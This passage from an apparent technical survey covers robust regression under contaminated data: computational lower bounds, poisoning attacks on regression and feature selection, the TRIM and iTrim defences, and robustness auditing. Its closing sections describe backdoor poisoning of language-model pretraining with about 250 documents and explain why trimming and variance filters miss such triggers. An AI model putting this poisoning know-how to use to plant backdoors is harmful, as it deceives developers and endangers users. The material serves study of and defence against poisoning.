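A filter avoids the search over candidates, but it must still look for sparse directions with too much variance. This problem, sparse principal component analysis, appears to be hard for fast algorithms even on clean data.

*Robust Sparse Estimation Tasks in High Dimensions* (Li, 2017) gives a fast algorithm for estimating a sparse mean from corrupted data, which needs about k² log p / ε² samples for an error of order ε. Without corruption, averaging each feature and keeping the k largest averages is also fast and needs only about k log p / ε² samples. Li conjectured that every fast algorithm needs the larger number when data are corrupted, because any way of detecting the outliers seems to require sparse principal component analysis.

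The extra factor of k comes from the matrix H that filters use in place of a sparse direction. The absolute values of H's entries must sum to at most k, but many matrices within this limit do not correspond to any sparse direction.

In a clean sample, the entries of the covariance matrix differ from their true values by chance, and the largest errors are of order √(log p / n). Since H can put its weight on the worst entries, chance alone can inflate the variance that the filter measures by as much as

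k √(log p / n).

This is small only if n is well above k² log p. Along true k-sparse directions, chance inflates the variance by only about √(k log p / n), so k log p samples would be enough.

### Statistical-query lower bounds

Another substitute might conceivably avoid this loss. An attack on a sparse mean shows why that is difficult. Suppose that k features each have a true mean of τ/√k, so that the mean vector has length τ, and all other features have mean zero. The adversary gives the corrupted samples a mean of

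−(1 − ε)τ / (ε√k)

on the k relevant features. The average of every feature is then zero in the combined data, so averages no longer show which features are relevant. What remains is a covariance of about τ²/(εk) between each pair of relevant features. Chance errors in the covariances are of order √(log p / n), so these pairs stand out only once n exceeds about

k² ε² log p / τ⁴.

At τ = ε, the smallest mean that one could hope to detect, this is k² log p / ε².

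*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) proves that statistical query algorithms, which access the data only through approximate averages, cannot do much better. The theorem assumes that the mean has length 1, the allowed error is ½, p is at least 8k², and the contamination fraction is k^(−c/4) for some constant c between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, an algorithm must either make more than polynomially many queries or use an average so precise that estimating it takes about k^(2−3c) samples, which is nearly k² for small c.

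Liu and Novikov extend the argument to sparse regression with independent Gaussian features. They show that when n is at most k^1.99, a statistical query algorithm needs a super-polynomial number of queries to guarantee even a small constant coefficient error. Their theorem requires k to lie between p^0.01 and √p, and ε to be at least of order 1/√(log p). With 10,000 features and a constant of 1, the condition on ε would require contamination of about 33% or more. The result therefore describes how the difficulty grows in very large problems, and does not prove that a particular dataset with 5% contamination is hard.

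These lower bounds limit running time. They do not rule out estimation from smaller samples, since a slow statistical query algorithm can estimate the sparse mean from about k log p samples. A fast algorithm could also avoid the bounds if it is not a statistical query algorithm. The standard example of an algorithm outside this class is Gaussian elimination, which solves exact systems of equations in a way that algorithms limited to approximate averages cannot reproduce.

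Fast algorithms also lose a little accuracy when the adversary can replace samples. For the mean of a Gaussian without sparsity, they reach an error of order ε√(log(1/ε)). Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that a statistical query algorithm needs at least p^(c log^(1/4)(1/ε)) steps, for some constant c, to remove the √(log(1/ε)) factor, so the exponent grows as ε shrinks. The factor is only 1.7 at 5% contamination. The bound does not apply under Huber's model, where fast algorithms can reach an error of order ε.

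### Reductions from planted clique

A reduction shows that a fast algorithm for one problem would also give a fast algorithm for another that researchers believe to be hard. It therefore gives evidence against all fast algorithms for the first problem, including undiscovered ones. Brennan and Bresler (2020), in *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage*, start from the planted clique problem. Someone draws a random graph on N vertices, joining each pair with probability one half, and may then secretly join K of the vertices to one another. The task is to tell whether this has happened.

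In a graph with a million vertices, a planted clique of 100 is far larger than any that would arise by chance. Examining every set of slightly more than 40 vertices would detect it but take far too long. Known fast methods work only when the clique contains at least about √N of the graph's N vertices, or 1,000 here, and according to the planted clique conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm can do substantially better.

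Brennan and Bresler's reduction turns such a graph into a regression dataset. The corrupted samples must come from the hidden clique. If the reduction added them itself, it could also label them for the regression algorithm, which would then only have to solve the easy problem of regression on clean samples.

For a coefficient error of τ, Brennan and Bresler deduce that fast algorithms need at least about k²ε²/τ⁴ samples, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the number from the covariance calculation above. The bound is about k²/ε² samples for an error of order ε, but only about k² for an error of order √ε. Liu and Novikov's algorithm comes close to the k² bound for features with light tails. The number of samples it needs is k² times a power of log p, plus k log p / ε.

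The weak point of Brennan and Bresler's lower bound for regression is its assumption that planted clique remains hard when the solver receives a hint, for example that the vertices fall into K equal groups with one clique member in each. This assumption is stronger than the usual conjecture, and they know of no reduction from ordinary planted clique. They support it by showing that statistical query algorithms and low-degree polynomial tests fail on the versions with hints. If a fast algorithm could exploit the hint, the lower bound would lose its support, even if the ordinary problem remained hard.

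### Unknown correlations

The requirement grows again if features are correlated in an unknown way and the target error is below order σ√ε. An adversary can then hide the excess variance as well. Suppose 5% of samples are corrupted and the clean samples have a mean of 0.1 in some sparse direction. To cancel this mean, the corrupted samples must average −1.9, which adds 0.19 to the variance. If the clean variance in that direction is 0.85 rather than 1, the total is still about 1. Without knowing the clean variance, a learner cannot detect the corruption from the averages or the covariances.

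*Robust Sparse Mean Estimation via Sum of Squares* (2022) proves its lower bound with a more careful construction, which also makes the average cube match that of a normal distribution. A learner must then examine averages of products of four features, and the number of samples needed to simulate a precise enough query rises to nearly k⁴. Liu and Novikov prove a similar bound for sparse regression. With at most k^3.99 samples, a statistical query algorithm needs a super-polynomial number of queries to achieve an error well below √ε.

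For any fixed whole number t of at least 2, their algorithms reach an error of order σε^(1−1/(2t)) with about k^(2t) log p / ε^(2t−1) samples, provided the features satisfy suitable moment conditions. The σε^(3/4) guarantee is the case t = 2, and a larger t reduces the error but requires more samples. At 5% contamination, ignoring constants, the error is 0.106σ for t = 2 and 0.082σ for t = 3, compared with 0.05σ for the minimax order. The sample size grows as k⁴ for t = 2 and k⁶ for t = 3.

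A better trade-off may be possible. For estimating sparse means with unknown covariance, a fast algorithm achieves error ε with k⁴/ε² samples, both up to logarithmic factors. Liu and Novikov report that simple attempts to adapt it to regression fail, and leave open whether any fast regression method can achieve this accuracy with a number of samples polynomial in k.

### Sample sizes for 10,000 features

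The table compares these requirements for p = 10,000 and k = 30. It uses natural logarithms, sets all constants to 1 and leaves out factors that depend on ε.

| Samples | Value | Where the number comes from | Is it necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| k log p | 276 | Slow methods, and the lasso on clean data | Yes, apart from constants and the exact form of the logarithm |
| k² log p | 8,300 | Fast robust methods with independent features | Probably for fast methods, apart from logarithms |
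| k³ log² p | 2.3 million | Barik and Honorio's proof for their lifted matrix | No known reason |
| k⁴ log p | 7.5 million | Fast methods with unknown correlations and an error below order σ√ε | Probably for fast methods, apart from logarithms |

The k³ requirement is a feature of one proof, and no lower bound supports it.

Achieving an error of order σε at 5% contamination multiplies the sample counts in the first two rows by an omitted factor of 1/ε² = 400, raising them to about 110,000 and 3.3 million.

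Sparsity may also reduce the number of samples a fast method needs by less than one would expect. A fast robust method that ignores sparsity needs about p/ε² samples when the features are independent, up to logarithmic factors. In this example, k² log p is 8,300 and p is 10,000, so the sparse method has almost no advantage. With k = 5, k² log p would be 230 and the reduction would be large. Once k exceeds √p, which is 100 here, the lower bounds of order k² no longer apply, because a method for dense coefficients can use fewer samples.

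### Unknown correlations with dense coefficients

Three recent papers examine the trade-offs of faster computation in dense regression, where all p coefficients may be nonzero. Their sample sizes therefore depend on p instead of k.

When features are correlated, a fast method can estimate their covariance matrix robustly, use it to remove the correlations, and then achieve an error of order σε log(1/ε). This takes about p²/ε² samples, whereas a slow method needs only p/ε². *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) gives a fast algorithm that avoids estimating the covariance matrix and needs about p/ε⁴ samples. Ignoring logarithms, this is fewer than p²/ε² when ε is larger than 1/√p, which is 1% for 10,000 features.

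The saving comes with a larger error. The error is of order σ√(εκ), where κ is the condition number, the largest variance of the features in any direction divided by the smallest. The guarantee holds only if εκ is below some constant. With 5% contamination and κ = 10, the error is of order 0.71σ, compared with 0.05σ for the minimax error.

The condition number κ matters because the gradient is weak in directions where the features vary little. If the features are scaled so that the largest variance is 1, a coefficient error of D in the direction with the smallest variance produces a gradient of only D/κ, but corruption can distort the estimated gradient by about √ε D. A straightforward robust gradient method therefore needs √ε κ, and hence εκ², to be small. Analysing the error in predictions instead of coefficients relaxes this to a limit on εκ. An earlier algorithm also needed only this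 weaker condition, but the number of samples it required grew with p².

Adil and colleagues also prove two lower bounds. When εκ is small, a statistical query algorithm that achieves an error below order √(εκ) needs either exponentially many queries or a query that takes about p² samples to simulate, ignoring factors that depend on ε and κ. The dependence on ε is exponential, so the bound is informative only if ε is at least of order 1/log p.

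The second bound covers larger values of εκ and concerns low-degree polynomials. These are tests that add and multiply a limited number of data entries at a time, and researchers use their failure as evidence that a problem is hard for all fast algorithms. It suggests that a fast method may need at least

min(pε²κ², p²ε²)

samples, up to logarithms, to do much better than setting every coefficient to zero. For p = 10,000, κ = 100 and 5% contamination, both expressions equal 250,000, or 25 samples per feature. When κ is below √p, Adil and colleagues know of no fast algorithm that matches this bound, so the true requirement could be higher.

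### False responses with genuine features

The calculation that gave 0.17σ assumed that the adversary could fake features. To make the two vectors indistinguishable, the adversary needed extra samples with large |⟨x, h⟩|, where the vectors' predictions differ most. If the features are genuine and the chance of corruption is at most 5% at every feature value, the adversary can hide the difference only where |⟨x, h⟩| is at most 0.132σ. For vectors 0.166σ apart, about 43% of samples lie outside this range and can be used to tell which vector is correct.

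In *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, Diakonikolas and colleagues determine how much a learner can gain from this. The minimax error for dense coefficients is of order

σ ( √(p/n) + ε / √(log(nε²/p + e)) ),

where e is about 2.718. The second term now tends to zero as n grows, even if ε stays fixed. They also report that an earlier proof, which claimed that no method could beat order σε in this setting, is incorrect.

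For one feature, their estimator keeps only the samples with |x| ≥ t and fits the slope that minimizes total absolute error. A false response of a given size changes the implied slope less when the feature value is large, so the effect of contamination falls from about σε to σε/t. But a higher t leaves fewer samples. For a million samples and 5% contamination, the recommended t is about 2, which keeps roughly 48,000 samples and halves the effect of the contamination, ignoring constants.

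More samples reduce the contamination term further, but extremely slowly. Reducing it to a tenth of σε would take about 10⁴⁶ samples, even with one feature. The improvement therefore matters mainly for understanding the limits of the problem.

With many features, the estimator has to examine every direction separately, because the samples with large values differ from one direction to another. Keeping the longest feature vectors does not work, because vectors with thousands of independent features all have nearly the same length.

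Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that a statistical query algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or exponentially precise averages to achieve error below order σε. They give a similar bound for low-degree polynomials. Extra data would not help a fast algorithm get below this error, unlike in sparse regression with independent features, where k² log p samples make the problem manageable.

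### Exact responses among random errors

A gap can appear even when the errors are independent of the features. In Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2025), *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination*, a share α of the responses is exactly right and the rest contain such errors. A slow search needs only about p/α samples to find the dense coefficients exactly, because wrong coefficients almost never fit more than p samples.

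Known fast methods, including the Huber loss, need about p/α² samples. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that a fast statistical query algorithm needs at least about √p/α², up to logarithms. For 10,000 features and three values of α, the orders are:

| Share of exact responses | Slow search, p/α | Lower bound for fast methods, √p/α² | Known fast methods, p/α² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1 million |
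| 1% | 1 million | 1 million | 100 million |
| 0.1% | 10 million | 100 million | 10 billion |

The lower bound exceeds the slow search's requirement only when α, the share of exact responses, is below 1/√p, or 1% here. When α is larger, the bound does not rule out a fast method that needs no more samples than the slow search. Diakonikolas and colleagues conjecture that the true requirement for fast methods is p/α² samples, but their example cannot prove this because a fast algorithm can solve that example with about √p/α² samples.

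In the example, every error is a multiple of a small spacing proportional to α, with probabilities that follow a bell curve. Zero is one of the multiples, so a share α of the responses is exact. These errors look almost the same as Gaussian noise to an algorithm that uses only approximate averages. The true coefficient vector has length only about α, and detecting such a weak signal in Gaussian noise takes about √p/α² samples.

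The regular spacing might also help lattice reduction, a fast technique for finding whole-number solutions to equations, which lies outside the statistical query class. Combining p + 1 samples so that their features cancel gives an equation whose unknowns are whole numbers, and lattice reduction can solve such equations when the data are precise enough. It would solve this particular example, but it would not handle errors without such a pattern.

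## What does this theory say about deliberate data poisoning?

Contamination theory gives guarantees against every adversary who corrupts at most a fraction ε of the samples. Researchers studying data poisoning, the deliberate insertion or alteration of training samples, usually start with a particular learner and look for the samples that harm it most. A defence that withstands every attack tried so far may still have no useful worst-case guarantee.

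### The attacker's two-level problem

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, state the attacker's task as one optimisation problem inside another. Against the lasso, the attacker chooses a set P of εn false samples to

maximise E(β̂(P)),  where β̂(P) minimises (1/2n) Σ (y_i − ⟨x_i, β⟩)² + λ‖β‖₁.

The sum covers both the clean samples and P, and E is the mean squared error on separate clean data. The inner problem is the learner's ordinary fit, which the attacker has to anticipate. An attacker who wants to change only certain predictions would measure E on those alone.

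The ten-sample example shows why the inner problem matters. Nine clean samples have x = 1 or x = −1, with y = x. An attacker chooses the tenth sample, with a response between −10 and 10, to make the least-squares slope as low as possible. The slope is (9 + xy)/(9 + x²). With y = −10, its lowest value is −1.24, at x ≈ 4.03. The more extreme sample (10, −10) lowers the slope only to −0.83, because it pulls the fitted line towards a slope of −1, while (4.03, −10) pulls it towards about −2.5.

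The best attack also depends on the defence. Suppose the learner fits least squares, drops the sample with the largest error and fits again. The false sample at x = 4.03 misses the first fitted line by 5.0, while each clean sample misses it by 2.24, so the learner drops the false sample and finds the true slope of 1. With the sample at (10, −10) instead, the learner keeps the false sample and the slope stays negative. An attack tuned to least squares can therefore make trimming look safer than it is.

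With many features there is no such formula. Jagielski and colleagues move the false samples step by step in the direction that increases E, refitting the model as they go. The search can stop at a local maximum, so it gives only a lower limit on the possible damage:

damage from a known attack ≤ worst damage within the budget ≤ bound in a theorem.

In some respects, the attacker in these studies has less freedom than in contamination theory. The attacker can add samples but cannot delete clean ones, and every value must stay within a normal range, usually 0 to 1 after rescaling. The range limit rules out the single huge row that Chen and colleagues used to defeat the lasso.

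### Poisoning the choice of features

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, attacked three linear methods for detecting malicious PDF files: the lasso, ridge regression (which penalises squared coefficients) and the elastic net (which mixes the two penalties). Each of the 114 features was the number of times a keyword occurred in a file, capped at 20. The researchers trained on 300 files, tested on 5,000 and averaged the results over five random draws. They added as many as 75 false samples, or 20% of the enlarged training set.

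At 20% poisoning, the lasso's classification error rose from 2% to 20%. The other two methods did slightly better. The lasso's choice of features broke down much earlier. To measure this, the researchers compared the k features with the largest coefficients before and after the attack. If c features appear in both lists, the index is

(cp − k²) / (k(p − k)).

The index equals 1 for identical feature lists and averages 0 for random ones. Two random lists of k = 30 features, drawn from p = 114, share about eight. For the lasso, the index fell close to zero with less than 5% poisoning, which is at most 15 false samples added to 300 clean ones.

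Xiao and colleagues conclude that an attacker can control feature selection almost arbitrarily. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, because the attack disrupted the selection but did not direct it towards features chosen in advance. They suggest that ridge regression was less affected because it spreads weight over more features, which limits the influence of each sample.

The attack worked about as well when the researchers computed it from 300 other files, so keeping the training data secret offered little protection. However, *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) constructs a feature-selection problem in which secrecy does help. A few false samples can make the lasso select one particular irrelevant feature. An attacker who sees the data can work out which feature that is, but one who doesn't will fail with high probability.

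### Attacks on regression and the TRIM defence

Jagielski and colleagues attacked regressions that predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans and house prices. They used about 1,400 records from each dataset, a third of them for training, and poisoned 4% to 20% of the training data. Their strongest attacks changed both features and responses, and increased the mean squared error by a factor of up to 156. On the warfarin data, 20% poisoning changed the lasso's predicted dose by more than 139% for half of the patients and by more than 359% for a tenth of them. With 8% poisoning, the change for half of the patients was still about 75%.

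A much faster attack needed only the means and covariances of the data and some queries to the model. It took about a tenth of a second on the house data, compared with five to seven minutes for the full optimisation. It was usually somewhat less harmful, but did 11% more damage to the lasso on the loan data.

Jagielski and colleagues propose a defence called TRIM, which starts from a random subset of the data and alternates between fitting and trimming, keeping as many samples as there are clean ones. With a lasso penalty, it has the same objective as sparse least trimmed squares. For ridge regression and the lasso, TRIM's error stayed within 1% of the unpoisoned model's, except in one case, where it was 6% lower. Huber regression sometimes did worse than no defence. In one test on house prices, the attack multiplied ridge regression's error by 60, and switching to the Huber loss more than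 tripled that error.

The researchers also prove a bound that makes no assumptions about how the data arose. Let a be the number of false samples divided by the number of clean samples, r. For least squares without a penalty, the argument is short:

1. TRIM could keep exactly the r clean samples, so at the global minimum its total squared error is no larger than that of an ordinary fit to the clean data.

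2. At least (1 − a)r of the samples it keeps are clean, because there are only ar false ones.

3. The mean squared error on those clean samples is therefore at most 1/(1 − a) times that of the ordinary fit. For a = 0.2, which means ε is about 17%, the factor is 1.25.

The bound does not cover the clean samples that TRIM discards. In the earlier example with two features that agree in 80 of 100 samples, the model that uses only the wrong feature is a global minimum and satisfies the theorem. But its predictions are off by 2 on ten of the 90 clean samples, so its mean squared error on the clean data is 0.44, compared with zero for the true model.

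Jagielski and colleagues argue that when a is small, the error on the kept clean samples should be close to the error on all clean samples. That would be reasonable for a random subset, but TRIM keeps the samples its model fits best. They also acknowledge that the algorithm may find only a local minimum, a case the theorem does not cover.

### What a stronger attacker could exploit

TRIM achieved its near-perfect results against attacks computed by solving the two-level problem for a learner with no defence. An attacker who knew that the learner used TRIM could include the trimming loop in the inner problem and try to steer TRIM to a wrong stopping point. The earlier example with ten relevant features shows that such points exist at 10% contamination, even when each false value looks ordinary.

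TRIM also requires the number of false samples as an input, and the experiments used the correct number. To test the effect of a wrong number, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, poisoned the same three datasets at a rate of 4% and ran TRIM with assumed rates from 0% to 10%. Error rose when the assumed rate was too low, because false samples stayed in the data, and also when it was too high, because TRIM removed useful clean samples.

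The proposed remedy, iTrim, runs TRIM with increasing assumed poisoning rates and stops when the training error no longer falls noticeably. Across 26 datasets and seven regression methods, it consistently did better than TRIM when both allowed for up to 14% poisoning. On the warfarin data, 2% poisoning raised the median error of the seven methods from 8.49 to 11.07, and iTrim lowered it to 8.51.

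The stopping rule relies on a sharp drop in training error once the last false sample is removed. The attack in these tests produced such a drop because it paired plausible features with responses at the opposite end of the permitted range. An attacker could make the drop more gradual by giving the false samples smaller errors of varying sizes.

In the same warfarin test, the attack raised plain Huber regression's error only from 8.40 to 8.46. Jagielski and colleagues reported poor results for Huber regression, but their earlier attacks usually tuned the features as well as the responses. The attack in this test falsified the responses but kept the feature values realistic, and in theory a robust loss should do well in that case.

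### Poisoning before dimension reduction

Many analysts compress a long list of features into a few combinations and then fit a regression to those, and an attacker can target either step. Liu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning*, assume that the clean features lie close to a subspace of dimension d, so that each sample is roughly a mixture of d basic patterns. Their method finds the r samples that best fit a subspace of this kind, then applies trimmed least squares to the compressed data. The user must supply d and a lower bound on the number of clean samples.

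Without noise, the true subspace can be reliably recovered only if the attacker adds fewer than r − s false samples. Here r is the number of clean samples, which lie in a subspace of dimension d, and s is the largest number of them that fit in a subspace of dimension d − 1. With r − s false samples that point in a new direction, the attacker can create a second subspace of dimension d that contains them and those s clean samples. Both subspaces then contain r samples, and no method can reliably tell which is correct. With fewer false samples, an exhaustive search finds the correct one.

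For the regression step, they bound the expected squared difference in predictions by

4σ² (1 + √(1/(1 − a)))²,

times a logarithmic factor. Even when a is close to zero, this is about 16σ² before the logarithm. By comparison, the minimax squared error at 5% contamination with independent Gaussian features and plenty of data is of order 0.0025σ². The bound would also imply that the attacker can do nothing if there is no noise and a is below 1. The two-feature example contradicts this, so the result needs a further condition on how much the clean features vary.

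The exact method takes exponential time, so the researchers tested a version that alternates between fitting and trimming. The task was to identify malicious web domains in 18,000 samples from a company's network traffic, with three months of data for training and a fourth for testing. The accuracy of ordinary ridge regression fell sharply after about 4,000 samples were false. The new method's accuracy stayed almost perfect until more than 10,000 were false, which Liu, Li and colleagues describe as 55% of the data. If false samples really were the majority, an attacker could have generated them all from a different linear model and made the method learn that model instead of the true one. The method succeeded at that level, so the attack, which Xiao and colleagues had designed for ordinary linear models, was far from the worst possible.

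### How few samples support a conclusion?

An analyst can also ask the reverse question of how few samples would have to be removed from a finished regression to overturn its conclusion. Broderick, Giordano and Meager proposed this measure. Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, call it finite-sample stability and take the sign of one coefficient as the conclusion. A low value means that the conclusion depends on a small group of samples, but not that any of them is false.

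Suppose an analyst could prove that removing any set of up to q samples leaves the sign of a least-squares coefficient unchanged. If an attacker had added at most q samples, least squares on the clean data would have to give the same sign, because removing the attacker's samples is one of the removals the proof covers. A larger q would protect against more poisoning. This argument requires no assumptions about the distribution of the data, but it does not cover an attacker who deleted clean samples.

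An analyst can prove that a result is unstable by finding one set of samples whose removal changes it, but proving stability requires ruling out every such set. For 1,000 samples and q = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets to check. The problem is easy in some cases, such as fitting a line through the origin. The slope then has the same sign as the sum of the products x_i y_i, so the analyst can sort the products and remove the largest ones of that sign first. With several features, each removal also changes how the fit divides the signal among the coefficients, so sorting no longer works.

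Approximations can miss a fragile conclusion because bad samples mask one another. With a second copy of (10, −10) in the ten-sample example, the slope is −0.91. Removing either copy alone raises it by only 0.08, so adding the separate effects predicts a slope of about −0.76 without both copies, but the actual slope is 1. A greedy search that removes the most influential sample, refits and repeats would find the pair. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) report in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* that many approximations fail to detect fragility in least squares on realistic data. Only a simple recursive greedy algorithm passed all their tests.

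But a greedy search's failure to find a small, decisive set of samples does not prove that none exists, and Moitra and Rohatgi point to simple datasets on which the search misses one. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) therefore emphasizes lower bounds on stability, and tests several algorithms on published regressions from economics and political science. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) likewise audits a single direction of the coefficient vector, since a study's main conclusion often depends on one. The same audit can find the smallest set of samples behind an individual prediction.

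### A near-constant number of documents

In pretraining, the first stage of training, large language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that developers collect mostly from the public web, where anyone can publish. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of this text, which for a large model would be an enormous amount. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead tested fixed numbers of poisoned documents in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

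The study covered 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of them were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, on about 10 or 40. The training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise, a hidden behaviour called a backdoor. With 250 documents the attack worked at every size, and with 100 it did not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest.

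Other tests gave similar results. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model that learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training on selected examples. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to answer harmful requests only after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference.

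The result covers simple backdoors and models of up to 13 billion parameters. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether pretraining backdoors survive realistic safety training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) nevertheless cites their study as evidence that they do. It examines a harder case, in which poisoned web text would have to make a finished AI agent take a harmful action, and cites 2026 work showing that poisoned content can get through realistic web-collection pipelines.

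Attacks without a trigger follow a different pattern. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies text planted in public discussions to make models favour one entity over another. A model with 65 million parameters preferred the favoured entity 55.3% of the time without poisoning, 58.3% when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned and 73.9% when 0.1% were. At 0.1%, fine-tuning on instructions reduced the increase from 18.6 to 7.4 percentage points. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% of the effect remained after fine-tuning.

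General damage to a model also depends on the poisoned share, ε. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse small language models became at predicting clean text, and found that the harm grew roughly as a power of ε. If the training objective changes smoothly with ε, poisoning moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε. Clean error is flat around its minimum, so it should rise as ε². The minimax prediction error in regression, of order σ²ε², also scales this way. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which smooth models of this kind cannot explain.

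They offer an explanation based on ridge regression with heavy-tailed data, where rare large values carry useful information. Clipping those values limits the harm from poisoned samples but also discards some of that information, so the best amount of clipping depends on ε, the poisoned share of the data. If the chance of a value above t falls as t^(−4), the harm grows as ε^0.67 when the number of features is proportional to the number of samples, and as ε^1.5 when data are ample. Halving ε then removes about 37% of the harm in the first case and 65% in the second. They present the link between this regression and language models as a hypothesis.

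### Why regression guarantees miss a backdoor

At the poisoning rate in the 13-billion-parameter model, an error of order σε would be about 0.0000016σ. The backdoor does not contradict the regression theorems, because their assumptions do not hold for a language model, which has no true linear coefficients β* to recover and can behave the same way with very different parameters. The theorems also concern average error on clean inputs, which rarely contain the trigger.

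A linear model with one extra feature shows how a fixed number of poisoned samples can be enough for an attack. Suppose that σ = 1 and the extra feature is zero in all of a million clean samples. An attacker adds 250 samples in which the feature is 1 and the response is 10 higher than it should be. Least squares then gives the feature a coefficient of about 10. The result would be the same with a billion clean samples, because a sample in which the feature is zero contains no information about its coefficient. The attack is diluted only by clean samples in which the feature is also 1. If there were 250 of those, the coefficient would fall to about 5.

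Predictions on ordinary inputs stay accurate, although the coefficient error is 10. The regression theorems exclude this case by assuming that every feature varies enough in the clean data. A lasso penalty may help, since using the rare feature must reduce the total error by more than the penalty on its coefficient. With λ proportional to √(log p / n), the number of false samples the attacker needs grows as √n. But if the analyst first rescales every feature to variance one, as is common, the rare feature becomes very large wherever it appears, and the required number no longer grows with n.

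Trimming does not find these samples, because the model fits them as well as the clean ones. A variance filter would also detect little, because at the true coefficients the false samples add only about 0.025 to the variance of the gradients along the extra feature, far below a threshold of order σ². Even trusted samples, which can be used to choose between rival linear models, would not help here unless some of them contained the trigger.

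Müller and colleagues observed a similar effect in nonlinear regression. An attack by Jagielski and colleagues placed false samples in extreme corners of the feature range, where clean samples are rare. With 10% poisoning, a neural network's mean squared error rose only from 0.051 to 0.055, because the network could fit both the false samples and the clean ones. This flexibility protected its average accuracy, but it also allows a model to learn a backdoor without getting worse at anything else.

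The linear example does not explain why 250 documents were enough to poison a language model but 100 were not. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain number of successive training steps that include poisoned text, which would explain why their attack was less efficient when they packed many poisoned samples into each step. They leave this hypothesis to future work.
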